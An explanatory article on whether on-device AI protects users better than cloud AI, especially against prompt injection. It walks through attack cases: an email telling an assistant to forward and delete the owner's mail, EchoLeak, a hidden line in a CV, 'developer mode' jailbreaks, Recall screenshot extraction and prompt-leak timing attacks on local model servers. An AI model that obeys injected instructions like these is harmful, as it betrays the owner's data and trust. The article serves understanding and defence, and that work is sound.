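# On-Device and Cloud AI: Does Keeping Data Local Protect Users Against Prompt Injection?

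## On-device AI, cloud AI and prompt injection explained

On-device AI runs on the user's phone or computer, while cloud AI runs on a company's servers and receives each request over the internet. Device makers present on-device AI as more private because messages, photos and files can stay on the device. Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to an AI model makes it follow the attacker's instructions. People disagree about how much local processing helps against it.

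Suppose someone unlocks their phone and asks its assistant to summarise an email from a stranger. Most of the email is ordinary, but the stranger has included a line instructing the assistant to forward all the owner's emails to an outside address and then delete them. If the assistant can send mail and follows the instruction, the stranger gets the emails without touching the phone or learning its passcode. The programmer Simon Willison gave almost this example in 2023, with an imaginary assistant named Marvin, in his running blog series *Prompt injection* (2025).

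In 2025, a team at Aim Security found that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attack they named EchoLeak. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Copilot carried out the instructions later, when the recipient asked it about something unrelated, and the data left through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft patched the flaw before any known attack. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so this case alone doesn't show whether a local model would have fared better.

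### Three places to run the model

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Here the input is the owner's request together with the text of the email, and the output is the summary.

With on-device inference, the assistant's software takes the email from the phone's storage, adds the owner's request and passes both to a model on the same phone. The operating system and the assistant handle the text, the owner reads the summary, and nobody at the AI company receives the email or the summary. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of its AI servers, adds that Apple keeps no privileged access to a user's device and that researchers can inspect the hardware and software. The email is less private than this may suggest, because the mail provider that delivered it may well hold a copy.

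With ordinary cloud inference, the phone encrypts the request and sends it to the company. Someone watching the network can see that the phone has contacted the service but can't read the request. The company has to decrypt it because the model can only process readable text, so whoever runs the service can in principle read the email too. Apple lists some ways this text can leak. A load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming traffic across servers, may log thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault. An administrator backing up a server during an outage may accidentally copy user data, and criminals steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. Outsiders generally can't verify a provider's promise to keep no logs. Apple published this list while introducing a rival design, so it had an interest in making the ordinary cloud look bad, though the weaknesses are familiar.

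Private cloud inference still sends text off the phone, but it is designed to prevent even the operator from reading it. In Apple's version, the phone first checks that the server runs software open to public inspection. It does this through attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a server is running. The phone then encrypts the request so that only such servers can decrypt it. The load balancer can read routing information but not the text. The server decrypts the email, produces the summary and deletes both. Apple says that even staff with administrative access can't read the request while the server is working on it.

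One assistant can use more than one of these arrangements. The Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 is a hybrid assistant that handles some requests on the phone and sends those too complex for the phone to Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, including those in which the model uses tools for the user, go to servers in Google's data centres. So the requests in which such an assistant does the most for its user may be the ones that leave the device.

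### How text becomes an instruction

Wherever the model runs, it processes all its input as one stream of text, the context window. For the summary, that stream holds the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email. Developers usually label these parts, but the labels do not force the model to treat them differently. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this is because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, a process that does not distinguish data from instructions.

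Models use style as well as labels to classify who wrote a passage. Researchers whose work Willison discussed in August 2026 found that style strongly affects this classification. When they reworded attack text so that it looked less like text typical of a given label, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have taken the two versions to mean the same thing.

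A model on its own only produces text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions it can call, such as sending a message, opening a link or looking up a contact. The developer describes the tools in the context window. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the details to fill in, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back into the context window for the model to read. Tools largely determine how much harm a hijacked assistant can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the tools would allow.

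Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after the researcher Riley Goodside drew attention to the problem. His simplest example is a translation app. The developer writes "Translate the following from English into French:" and the app adds whatever the user types. If the user types an instruction to ignore this and write a pirate poem in Spanish, the app returns the poem. This is direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies the hostile text.

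Indirect prompt injection places hostile text in content that a model reads for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and classified its delivery methods. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send them by email, trick a user into pasting them, or hide them in an image. In a test on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions that a human visitor could not see affected the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. This attack steals nothing and doesn't require the model to use any tools, because the applicant only wants a false assessment. A stranger could similarly send an email designed only to produce a misleading summary.

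People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish the two. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get answers that the model's maker trained it to refuse, perhaps by inventing a scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions or pretending to switch on a "developer mode". *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces Willison's definition, which limits "prompt injection" to attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text.

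The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for defence because a model can learn to refuse to explain how to make a weapon no matter who asks, but whether it should follow an injected instruction can depend on who wrote it. "Forward my last invoice to this address" is a reasonable request from the owner but a theft if a stranger wrote it, and the wording may not show which it is. The two attacks overlap in practice, since an attacker can put jailbreaking phrases into an email to make the injected instruction more likely to work.

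### What the device's own protections do

A passcode or biometric check authenticates the user by testing whether the person holding the phone is its owner. An iPhone also derives encryption keys from the passcode and a secret number fused into its chip, so an attacker has to make every guess on the phone itself. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying every combination of six lower-case letters and digits (36⁶, or about 2.2 billion) would take over five and a half years. Trying all one million six-digit codes would take less than a day, so for short codes the enforced delays matter more: one minute after the fourth wrong guess, eight hours after the ninth, and a disabled phone after the tenth. Face ID and Touch ID save the owner from typing the code dozens of times a day. According to the Apple (2026) platform security guide, the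 Secure Enclave, a processor separate from the main one, handles the face and fingerprint data. On Android, a fingerprint or face cannot unlock the phone's encrypted storage after a restart, and the owner must enter the PIN, pattern or password at least once every 72 hours.

Storage encryption makes the data on the phone's memory chip unreadable without the right keys. Apple's *Data Protection overview* says that an iPhone creates a new 256-bit key for every file, and that built-in apps such as Mail, Messages and Photos use the system by default. According to Apple's *Data Protection classes*, files in the strictest class become unreadable shortly after the phone locks, because the phone discards the key needed to read them. This takes about ten seconds if the owner has set the phone to require the passcode immediately. Other companies' apps use a less strict class by default, in which the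 key stays in memory from the first time the owner unlocks the phone after a restart, even while the phone is locked. When the owner is using the phone, as in the case of the stranger's email, the keys are available and software reads the files normally.

App sandboxing keeps apps out of one another's data. Android gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps them separate. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission, which the system blocks. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a similar arrangement, in which apps must use system services to get information outside their own files. A capable assistant needs a lot of this information. In Apple's demonstration, the new Siri searched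 the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted a party invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. Scientific American observes that this takes deep access to data that Apple has spent years walling off.

App permissions control what an app may access outside its sandbox. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the system grants low-risk permissions at installation, but an app must request access to sensitive data, such as location and contacts, while it is running. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* lists similar controls over contacts, calendars, photos and the microphone, and users can withdraw access later in Settings. Permissions are granted to the app, and its code determines how much data to pass to the model inside it. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* therefore advises developers not to give a model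 the whole contact list, even when the app has permission to read it, and instead to provide a tool that finds one contact by name.

### Who might try to get the data

People arguing about whether an assistant is "secure" can easily misunderstand each other if they have different attackers in mind. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, a technical account of Android's defences first published in 2019, groups threats into those involving physical access to the device, the network, untrusted code and untrusted content. With cloud inference, the provider and anyone who breaks into its servers are also potential attackers.

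| Adversary | What they start with | How they might reach the owner's data | Protection aimed at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | Its own servers, if requests go there | Reading, logging or keeping requests | On-device inference, private cloud inference |
| Someone who breaches the provider's servers | Stolen credentials or a software flaw | Copying many users' requests at once | On-device inference, private cloud inference, limits on what servers keep |
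| A network eavesdropper | A Wi-Fi access point or a position inside a network | Intercepting traffic, or tracking which services the phone contacts | Encryption in transit |
| A thief holding the phone | The locked device | Guessing the passcode or attacking the storage | Passcode or biometric check, storage encryption |
| A malicious app | A place on the phone and any permissions the owner has granted | Reading other apps' data or screens, or imitating a login page | Sandboxing, permissions |
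| A stranger who can only send text | An email address to write to, or a web page of their own | Writing instructions that the assistant will read | Model training, filters, limits on tools |

A stranger who sends an injected email does not fit neatly into the older list of threats. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* covers untrusted content mainly as a way to exploit faulty code, such as a bug in the software that plays media files. An injected email needs no such bug, and may succeed even when the mail app displays it correctly and the model processes it as usual.

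There are four views on how much the model's location matters. Some are about who can see the owner's data and others about who can steer the assistant, so a person could consistently hold more than one.

- Local processing protects users, because a request that never leaves the device cannot leak from a server. Apple has long promoted on-device processing on these grounds.
- A private cloud can protect users as well as the device does, provided that outsiders can verify what its servers run. Apple built Private Cloud Compute to meet that standard.
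- Location makes no difference to prompt injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* takes this position, after the browser company's researchers got injected instructions to work in 2026 on both a cloud product and a local one.
- On-device models are the easier target, because they are usually less powerful and so worse at telling an injected instruction from a genuine one. Brave accepts this too, but found that the local product it tested could do less damage, since it had no power to act on its own.

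## The case for keeping data on the device

The argument for on-device AI is that a company cannot read, keep, lose or hand over a request it never receives. Users of ordinary cloud inference have to trust the provider's promises about its staff, logs and security, most of which they don't need if they run the model locally.

*Preserving privacy and security in a generative AI world*, a 2023 blog post by the chip designer Qualcomm, is an early statement of this case. People already trust phones and laptops with sensitive information because encryption, passwords and biometric locks protect it. Qualcomm argued that a model on the same device "can rely on those same on-device security features". So someone willing to keep medical records on a phone should be about as willing to let a model on that phone read them. Qualcomm added that this willingness makes a local model more useful, since people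 will give it details they would keep from a cloud chatbot.

Its main example is a traveller looking for dinner. The assistant knows the traveller's allergies, budget and calendar, and contacts the cloud only to get a list of restaurants and book a table. Qualcomm sells the processors that run such models, so it had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the example fairly represents what people want from a local assistant. Even in this example, the restaurant listings bring text written by strangers into the model's context window, and the booking sends information out.

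### What the companies promise

Apple calls on-device processing the "cornerstone" of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and tells customers that "no one else can access your data — not even Apple". In its privacy notice dated 14 September 2026, Apple specifies that the models run entirely on the device "in many cases", for example to choose which notifications to show first. For tasks that need more computing power, the phone may send the request to Private Cloud Compute, and Apple promises that it will not keep the request or have access to it. Apple may still record the request's approximate size, the feature that produced it and how long it took, but says it cannot link these records to the user's account. Some questions also go to the web through Apple's search service. Users can switch on a log of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute.

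Google makes a more absolute promise about a smaller set of features. Gemini Nano is its AI model for phones, and AICore is the part of Android that runs it. Google's help page *About Android AICore*, as 9to5Google (2026) reported in May, describes these tools as "completely private" and says that sensitive information is "never sent to the cloud or to Google". The promise covers tasks that AICore performs, such as suggesting replies, summarising recordings and detecting scam messages, but not the separate Gemini app, which uses Google's servers.

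Google also explains how it enforces the promise. According to its developer page *Gemini Nano*, AICore has no direct internet access and has to download new models through a separate open-source app. It handles each request in isolation and stores no record of the input or output afterwards. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. Sandboxed code reads the conversation and passes it to the model, and the keyboard receives only the suggestions. This design protects the conversation from the keyboard's maker as well as from Google.

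Samsung describes its Galaxy AI features as a hybrid of device and cloud. Samsung's *Your Privacy, Secured* (2025) promises that personal data is "never stored long-term or used for AI training" in either place, which still allows short-term storage. Owners can turn off online processing, but they lose some features. According to the footnotes to Samsung's *Galaxy AI*, the writing assistant and transcript summaries require a network connection. A Samsung spokesman told the Manila Bulletin (2026) that "the intelligence lives on your device, not in the cloud", then described safeguards for the features that do use the cloud. According to SlashGear's *Samsung Users*, turning off online processing affects only Samsung's own features, so the Gemini and ChatGPT apps on the same phone still send data to servers.

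Microsoft made its strongest promise about Recall, a Windows feature that saves screenshots so that the user can search them later. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) describes Recall as a "completely private" photographic memory. Recall stores and analyses the screenshots on the PC, and Microsoft said it does not receive them, share them with other companies or train AI on them.

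Google and Microsoft can promise that data stays on the device because each is describing specific features that run locally. Apple and Samsung are describing a range of features, some of which need servers, so their promises also have to cover what happens to data on those servers. A customer who reads "on-device AI" on a box therefore can't tell from that phrase alone where a given feature will process a message.

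### What local processing removes

Running a feature entirely on the device removes or greatly reduces six risks of sending the request to a company.

- **Access by the provider.** The company's employees and administrators can't read the request, because it never reaches their machines.
- **Retention.** The provider has no copy to keep. The user doesn't need to worry about a forgotten log or a later change in the company's deletion policy.
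- **Use in training.** The provider can't train its next model on text it doesn't have.
- **Server breaches.** To collect many people's requests from local models, an intruder has to break into many devices instead of one provider's servers.
- **Legal demands on the provider.** A court can order a company to produce the records it holds, but not requests it never received. Investigators can still seize the device, or go to another company that has a copy of the same data, such as the user's email provider.
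- **Interception in transit.** The request doesn't cross a network, so an eavesdropper can't capture it or even see that the user contacted an AI service.

These are large gains, and they don't depend on the company behaving well in future. They also matter to organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance, where regulations often limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. According to their review of 71 studies, local inference gives users direct control over the model and the data, and limits the possible points of attack to the device itself.

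The device itself still has to be defended, and the research on defending it is lopsided. About a quarter of the attack studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concerned intellectual property, such as stealing the model, but half of the defence studies did. Roughly a third of the attack studies concerned adversarial attacks, which use crafted inputs to make a model go wrong, and they found no defence study devoted to these. Researchers have put much of their effort into protecting companies' models rather than the people who own the phones.

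Users can partly check that their data stays on the device by turning on Airplane mode. Google says that AICore's features work in this mode, and a feature that works with no connection must be using a model on the device. However, an app could still save the text and upload it when the connection returns.

### Testing the claim of confidentiality

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, September 2026) tested what happens to a prompt when people run a language model on their own computer. The tests used llama.cpp, a program that runs downloadable models, and LM Studio and Ollama, two popular applications that make local models easier to use. The four models came from different families and ranged from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

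One result directly supports the case for local processing. The researchers monitored 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to contact an outside machine. They also tested LM Studio and found no prompts leaving the computer. In this narrow respect, both applications did what their users expect.

Most of the study concerns what happens to the text after that. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the software into four "boundaries", meaning points at which it has to protect the user:

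- when it loads the model file
- when it should clear a prompt from memory
- when an application decides what to write to disk
- when one server has to keep several clients' conversations apart

To test confidentiality, they put a fresh random identifier into each prompt, after checking that it was not already in the place they planned to search. If they later found the identifier in memory, in a file or in someone else's conversation, they knew which prompt it had come from. Each identifier contained 122 random bits, so a chance match was practically impossible.

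A malicious model file could in principle take over the program before the user types anything. The researchers used an automated tool to feed altered files to llama.cpp's file reader more than 12 million times over 24 hours. The reader never crashed or loaded a malformed model, and the program also rejected malformed files they built by hand. These tests can't prove that the reader has no flaws, but they make it unlikely that the leaks the researchers found later began with a corrupted model.

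After the model had answered, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the program's memory. In a longer test, twelve clients used the same running server one after another, and the researchers then recovered 110 copies of text from eleven of them. These copies build up in normal use because the software duplicates the prompt as it reads the request, fits it into the model's chat format and prepares it for processing. It then marks the memory each copy used as free without erasing the contents.

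The researchers wrote a patch that erased some of these copies. It cut the amount of recoverable text by 69%, and the part they timed changed response times by less than 0.6%. But they could still recover text from eleven of the twelve clients, because erasing one copy of a prompt does little good if another remains. Moving part of the computation to a graphics processor didn't solve the problem either. After they shut the server down, they found no copies in the memory they examined.

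With the default settings the researchers tested, LM Studio wrote prompts to an unencrypted log on disk, where they remained readable days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the application stopped the logging. The researchers found no prompts in Ollama's files.

Several people or programs can share one llama.cpp server, each with its own access key. The server has an option to save conversations and restore them later. With this option on, a client could restore another client's conversation, and this worked in all 200 trials. The server checked that the client had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to them. When asked to continue the restored conversation, the model repeated the other client's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed the secret every time, Nemotron half the time and Phi-4 once in 50 trials.

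The researchers also found a subtler leak in the server's response times. To save work, the server keeps the results of processing the beginnings of earlier prompts. If a new prompt starts the same way, the answer begins sooner. With Qwen, it began after an average of 47 milliseconds instead of 1,150. An attacker with access to the server can therefore send a guess at how somebody's prompt began and tell from the delay whether it was right. In the researchers' samples, the delay separated right guesses from wrong ones perfectly for all four models, even over a real internet connection. The attacker has to guess the text and doesn't receive it, so this works best against prompts with predictable openings.

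Attacks between clients matter mainly when other people can reach the server. A search of internet scanning data on 4 July 2026 found 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama servers and 1,221 running llama.cpp. The researchers did not try to extract anything from these servers, so it is unclear how many would leak data. They ran their restoration and timing tests on llama.cpp's own server, and the conversation leak also requires a valid key and an option that the operator has to turn on.

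Every attack in the study requires the attacker to have some access already. To recover prompts from memory or a log, the attacker needs a program running under the user's account, and to attack another client's conversation, they need access to the server. Someone who uses a model on a well-maintained laptop with no other clients faces much less risk from these attacks than the paper's title suggests.

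Ibrahim and colleagues also did not test the models built into phones. Their results may not carry over, because phones sandbox apps from one another, whereas programs on a desktop computer often share one account. Still, the memory results suggest that a service such as AICore could keep no deliberate record of a prompt, as Google promises, and yet leave copies in memory for a while. Only a similar test on a phone would show whether it does.

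### Microsoft Recall

Recall shows that a feature can keep its data local and still make the owner's computer a better target. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. *TotalRecall* (Brinkmann, 2024) reports that Recall took a picture of the screen every five seconds and was on by default. A model on the PC analysed the pictures so that users could find something they had seen by describing it.

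Recall could work without sending any data to Microsoft, so it avoided all the server risks listed above. But it also created a record that had not existed before. Someone who broke into a PC with Recall could take the files and browsing history found on an ordinary PC, along with pictures of messages, documents and web pages that the owner had looked at and closed.

By early June 2024, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah had released TotalRecall, a free tool that could search and extract everything Recall had saved. GeekWire (2026) quotes Hagenah's description, "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed". Microsoft had said that Recall's pictures were encrypted. Both statements could be true if Microsoft meant whole-disk encryption, which protects a stolen computer that is switched off but does not stop software from reading files while the owner is signed in.

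That same month, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, required users to sign in with Windows Hello (the face, fingerprint or PIN check in Windows) before viewing their history, and encrypted the pictures so that they would unlock only after that check. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed Recall and limited the first preview to volunteer testers.

A fuller redesign followed in September. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes an enclave, a trusted execution environment inside the PC that even the machine's administrator can't read. Recall decrypts and searches the pictures there, and only the results the user asks for leave the enclave. The user's authorisation expires after a time, and Microsoft said this restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a genuine sign-in. David Weston, Microsoft's vice-president for operating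 system security, told SecurityWeek that users could also remove Recall completely. In the update, Microsoft acknowledged that moving AI onto the PC "creates unique security challenges".

Microsoft released Recall on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025 as an opt-in feature. GeekWire reports that the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned that month of "substantial and unacceptable" challenges and urged its administrators to disable Recall.

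In 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which gets around the enclave without attacking it. According to TechSpot, the tool runs with an ordinary user's permissions and does not break any encryption. It waits in the background until the owner opens Recall and signs in. The enclave then decrypts the pictures and passes them to AIXHost.exe, the program that displays them, and the tool collects them from there. Hagenah, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, wrote, "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall." The tool can also get the most recent saved picture without any Windows Hello check, according to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*.

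Hagenah had reported the method to Microsoft on 6 March. Microsoft replied that it was not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be running software as the signed-in user and Recall was working as documented. Malware in that position can indeed do a great deal of damage on any PC, but Microsoft had said its redesign would restrict malware that waits for the owner to sign in. The attack also exposes a weakness in Qualcomm's argument. Recall relies on the PC's biometric lock, as Qualcomm said a local model could, and the tool waits for the owner to open that lock.

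Recall's future is unclear. In April 2026, GeekWire estimated that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it, and reported that malicious hackers had already written code to copy its pictures. In October, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described a different memory app that Microsoft is testing, which saves only what the user selects instead of recording the screen automatically. But in November, FinanzNachrichten's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft apparently plans to make Recall more widely available after some changes.

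WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes Pantheon as a cloud program with no launch date. If Microsoft releases it in that form, users will choose between a large automatic record on their own PC and a much smaller, hand-picked one on a company's servers. The smaller cloud record could well be safer for someone mainly worried about malware, but someone worried about Microsoft or legal demands would have reason to prefer the PC.

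### Repairable faults and the missing threat

Supporters of local processing can fairly reply that these are faults in particular programs, and that developers can repair them. An LM Studio user can stop the logging by changing one setting. The developers of llama.cpp can make the server check who owns a conversation before restoring it. Hagenah has said a lasting fix for Recall is possible too. In an interview reposted on longform.social, he proposed displaying the pictures inside a protected process, or in some other way that keeps the raw data within the secure area, and called this "a bigger effort". None of these repairs requires the user to send data to a company. Customers of an ordinary cloud service, by contrast, have no setting that stops the provider's machines from handling readable text.

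This reply is a convincing defence of keeping data local, though some of the repairs will be harder than others. The memory patch left eleven of twelve clients exposed because a complete fix would require developers to find every place where the software copies a prompt. And a company may not hurry to fix something it doesn't regard as a vulnerability, as is the case with Microsoft and Recall.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent by keeping data on the device. The attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the model, not malware on the computer or a key to a server. Apple's privacy notice, Google's AICore help page and Samsung's 2025 statement explain where data goes, who can see it and how long anyone keeps it, but none of them mentions injected instructions. Researchers at RSAC have demonstrated such an attack on Apple's on-device model. Zhang and Couque describe filters that check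 Gemini Nano's inputs and outputs, but present them as a safeguard against unsafe content. Google covers injection in its advice to Android developers, which few phone buyers will read.

The clearest exception is *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, which Microsoft's security staff published in September 2026 for organisations that run AI on their own equipment. It tells readers to "assume prompt injection will occur" and warns that with local AI the attack can happen in the same place that holds the customer's data and passwords. It also warns that the customer has to make decisions about what to trust that a cloud provider would otherwise make.

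## The case that a verifiable private cloud is as safe as the device

Supporters of private cloud inference agree that a company should not be able to read its users' requests. They argue that a server can meet this standard as well as a phone can, if its design prevents the operator from reading requests and outsiders can check that design. Apple has developed this argument furthest. It designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, to make users' privacy depend on what the servers can do rather than on how Apple's staff behave.

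Even a perfect private cloud would share most of the phone's weaknesses, because the request starts on the phone and the answer comes back to it. Malware that can read the owner's screen can read both the request and the answer. The claim to test is therefore that sending the request to a server adds almost nothing to the phone's existing risks.

### Why some requests leave the phone

A conventional language model needs all its parameters in working memory while it runs, and a phone has little memory to spare. In 2026 Apple introduced two models for its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger one runs only on Apple's most capable hardware, where it is stored in flash, which is slower than working memory, and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Models on servers can be far bigger. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American, Apple's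 largest model is based on a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that size would take up 600 gigabytes.

Apple's published tests don't show how much a server model's larger size helps an ordinary user. Its graders were roughly 10% more satisfied with text answers from the most capable server model than from the standard one, but Apple compared its phone models only with its own earlier technology.

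In principle, a server could use homomorphic encryption to process a request without decrypting it. But the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that the technique does not scale to large language models, and *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the computation it requires as prohibitive.

A proposed method called Talaria needs less computation. A protected part of the server turns the text into a table of numbers, E, and adds a table of random numbers, M. An ordinary graphics processor, which holds the model's parameters W, receives only E + M and multiplies it by W. The protected part then subtracts MW, which it works out with the help of an earlier calculation, to get EW, the result it needs. In tests, this cut the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%, without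 changing the model's answers. But Talaria still needs protected hardware to hold the readable text.

PCC also lets the server read the text. Its security therefore depends on controlling everything else the server can do.

### How a request reaches the server and disappears

Suppose the phone needs a larger model to summarise the stranger's email. Apple describes roughly these steps:

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It adds routing information that leaves out the owner's identity, and a single-use credential. The credential relies on a blind signature, a technique in which the signer approves a token without seeing it. Apple can later confirm that the credential is genuine but can't tell whose it is.
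2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer proposes a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
4. The phone checks each server's attestation. The signed statement includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's software, which has to match an entry in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without detection.
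5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it.
6. One of the servers decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Apple also planned for deletion to fail. The server periodically recycles the memory that handled user data, in case any of the data remains. It also creates new random encryption keys for its storage at every restart, which makes anything written there earlier unreadable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that desktop programs for local models left readable prompts in memory, so in this respect PCC's design is more careful than some software people run at home.

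Apple built the system around five requirements.

| Requirement | What it rules out | How Apple tries to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Keeping requests for logs, debugging or any other later use | Deletion after each response, new storage keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Relying on outside equipment, such as a load balancer that can decrypt traffic | Encryption from the phone to the checked server |
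| No privileged runtime access | Staff logging in to a live server or loading extra software during an outage | No remote login or debugging tools, and only approved metrics leave the server |
| Non-targetability | Steering one person's requests to a compromised server | Anonymous credentials, the outside relay, encryption to a small group of servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Running software that differs from what researchers inspected | The public log, published software, attestation |

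Non-targetability limits what an attacker can do after compromising one server. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so the attacker can't use it to route a chosen victim's requests to that server, which can decrypt only a small portion of all users' traffic. To target a particular person, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system, and Apple thinks it would probably notice.

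Apple promised to publish each version of its PCC software within 90 days of its entry in the transparency log, so a phone could be using a version that no outsider has yet examined. The log would still preserve evidence of a bad release, which should deter Apple from making one deliberately, but it wouldn't protect the people who used PCC in the meantime.

### What inspection has turned up

In October 2024, Apple released tools for examining PCC, including a virtual copy of a server that researchers can run on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company also published some of the source code, such as the program that filters a server's logs, and offered rewards for finding serious flaws.

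Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used these tools to find such a flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a PCC server downloads software archives as it starts up and unpacks them with full administrative rights. The unpacking program added each archived file's name to a folder's address without checking the name, so an attacker could choose one that placed the file elsewhere on the server. Two safeguards could have prevented this, but in the published source code one was an empty function, and the other, a check of the archive's fingerprint, was optional. Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry (its operational records), including records about inference, to a machine he controlled.

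*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports Apple's reward for the discovery of the flaw. An attacker has to supply the server's configuration to skip the fingerprint check, so the flaw was probably more useful to an insider than to a remote hacker. The discovery partly supports Apple's case, since an outsider could find the flaw only because Apple had opened the system to inspection. It also shows the limits of attestation, which can confirm that a server is running the published software but not that the software is free of mistakes.

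Apple also pays for independent audits and publishes the results every quarter. *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026 and includes an opinion from the accountants Ernst & Young. The audits examine how Apple sets up, checks and protects the servers. Apple states that the audits offer no assurance about its AI services.

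### The move into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to servers it doesn't own. Its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs in Google's data centres on NVIDIA graphics processors, while Apple built its other server models for its own chips.

The Google servers combine protections from three manufacturers, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) creates a trusted execution environment on the server, much like the enclave that Recall uses on a PC. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends this protection to the graphics processor, where most of the model's computation runs. Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server starts up with the right software.

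Apple did not think this was enough and added its own protections. Attestation of any part that could leak user data if compromised has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Roots of trust are the components whose signatures all the other checks depend on. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) points out that an attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google therefore could not break the chain of checks. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. It can add entries but cannot quietly alter old ones, which should make it harder for someone to slip in a doctored machine. The keys that identify a genuine server are kept in a separate virtual machine, away from the programs that handle incoming data.

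Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave more detail at a conference later that month. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Krstić ranked cloud AI on four levels:

- **Level 0** relies largely on the provider's policies.
- **Level 1** adds sealed servers that outsiders can audit.
- **Level 2** adds anonymous access, non-targetability and public verification.
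- **Level 3** adds defences against tampering with hardware and against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

Krstić said Apple had not lowered its standards for the move to Google. An Apple executive devised this scale, so it favours the things Apple has worked on. But it does separate protections that companies often group together as "confidential computing".

It is less clear how much of the June plan Apple has delivered. Apple said in June that the Google servers would move "gradually" towards the complete set of protections over the summer. It also promised to publish all the software, provide inspection tools, give researchers access to live servers and update its security guide. The conference talk took place as planned. In July, InfoQ reported that the service was still a preview and that the updated guide and the full documents for researchers were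 due later in the year. Apple does not mention Google's data centres in its privacy notice of 14 September, or say whether the full protections are in place. Scientific American wrote in June that, until outsiders can inspect the arrangement, its security rests largely on Apple's word. Outsiders have inspected the original PCC for two years, but that record shouldn't automatically count in favour of the new version.

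There is also a legal objection. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the protections work, an order to hand over users' requests would produce nothing, because Google has no readable copy. An order to help tamper with the servers would be more worrying, because they are in Google's buildings.

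### Which Siri requests go where

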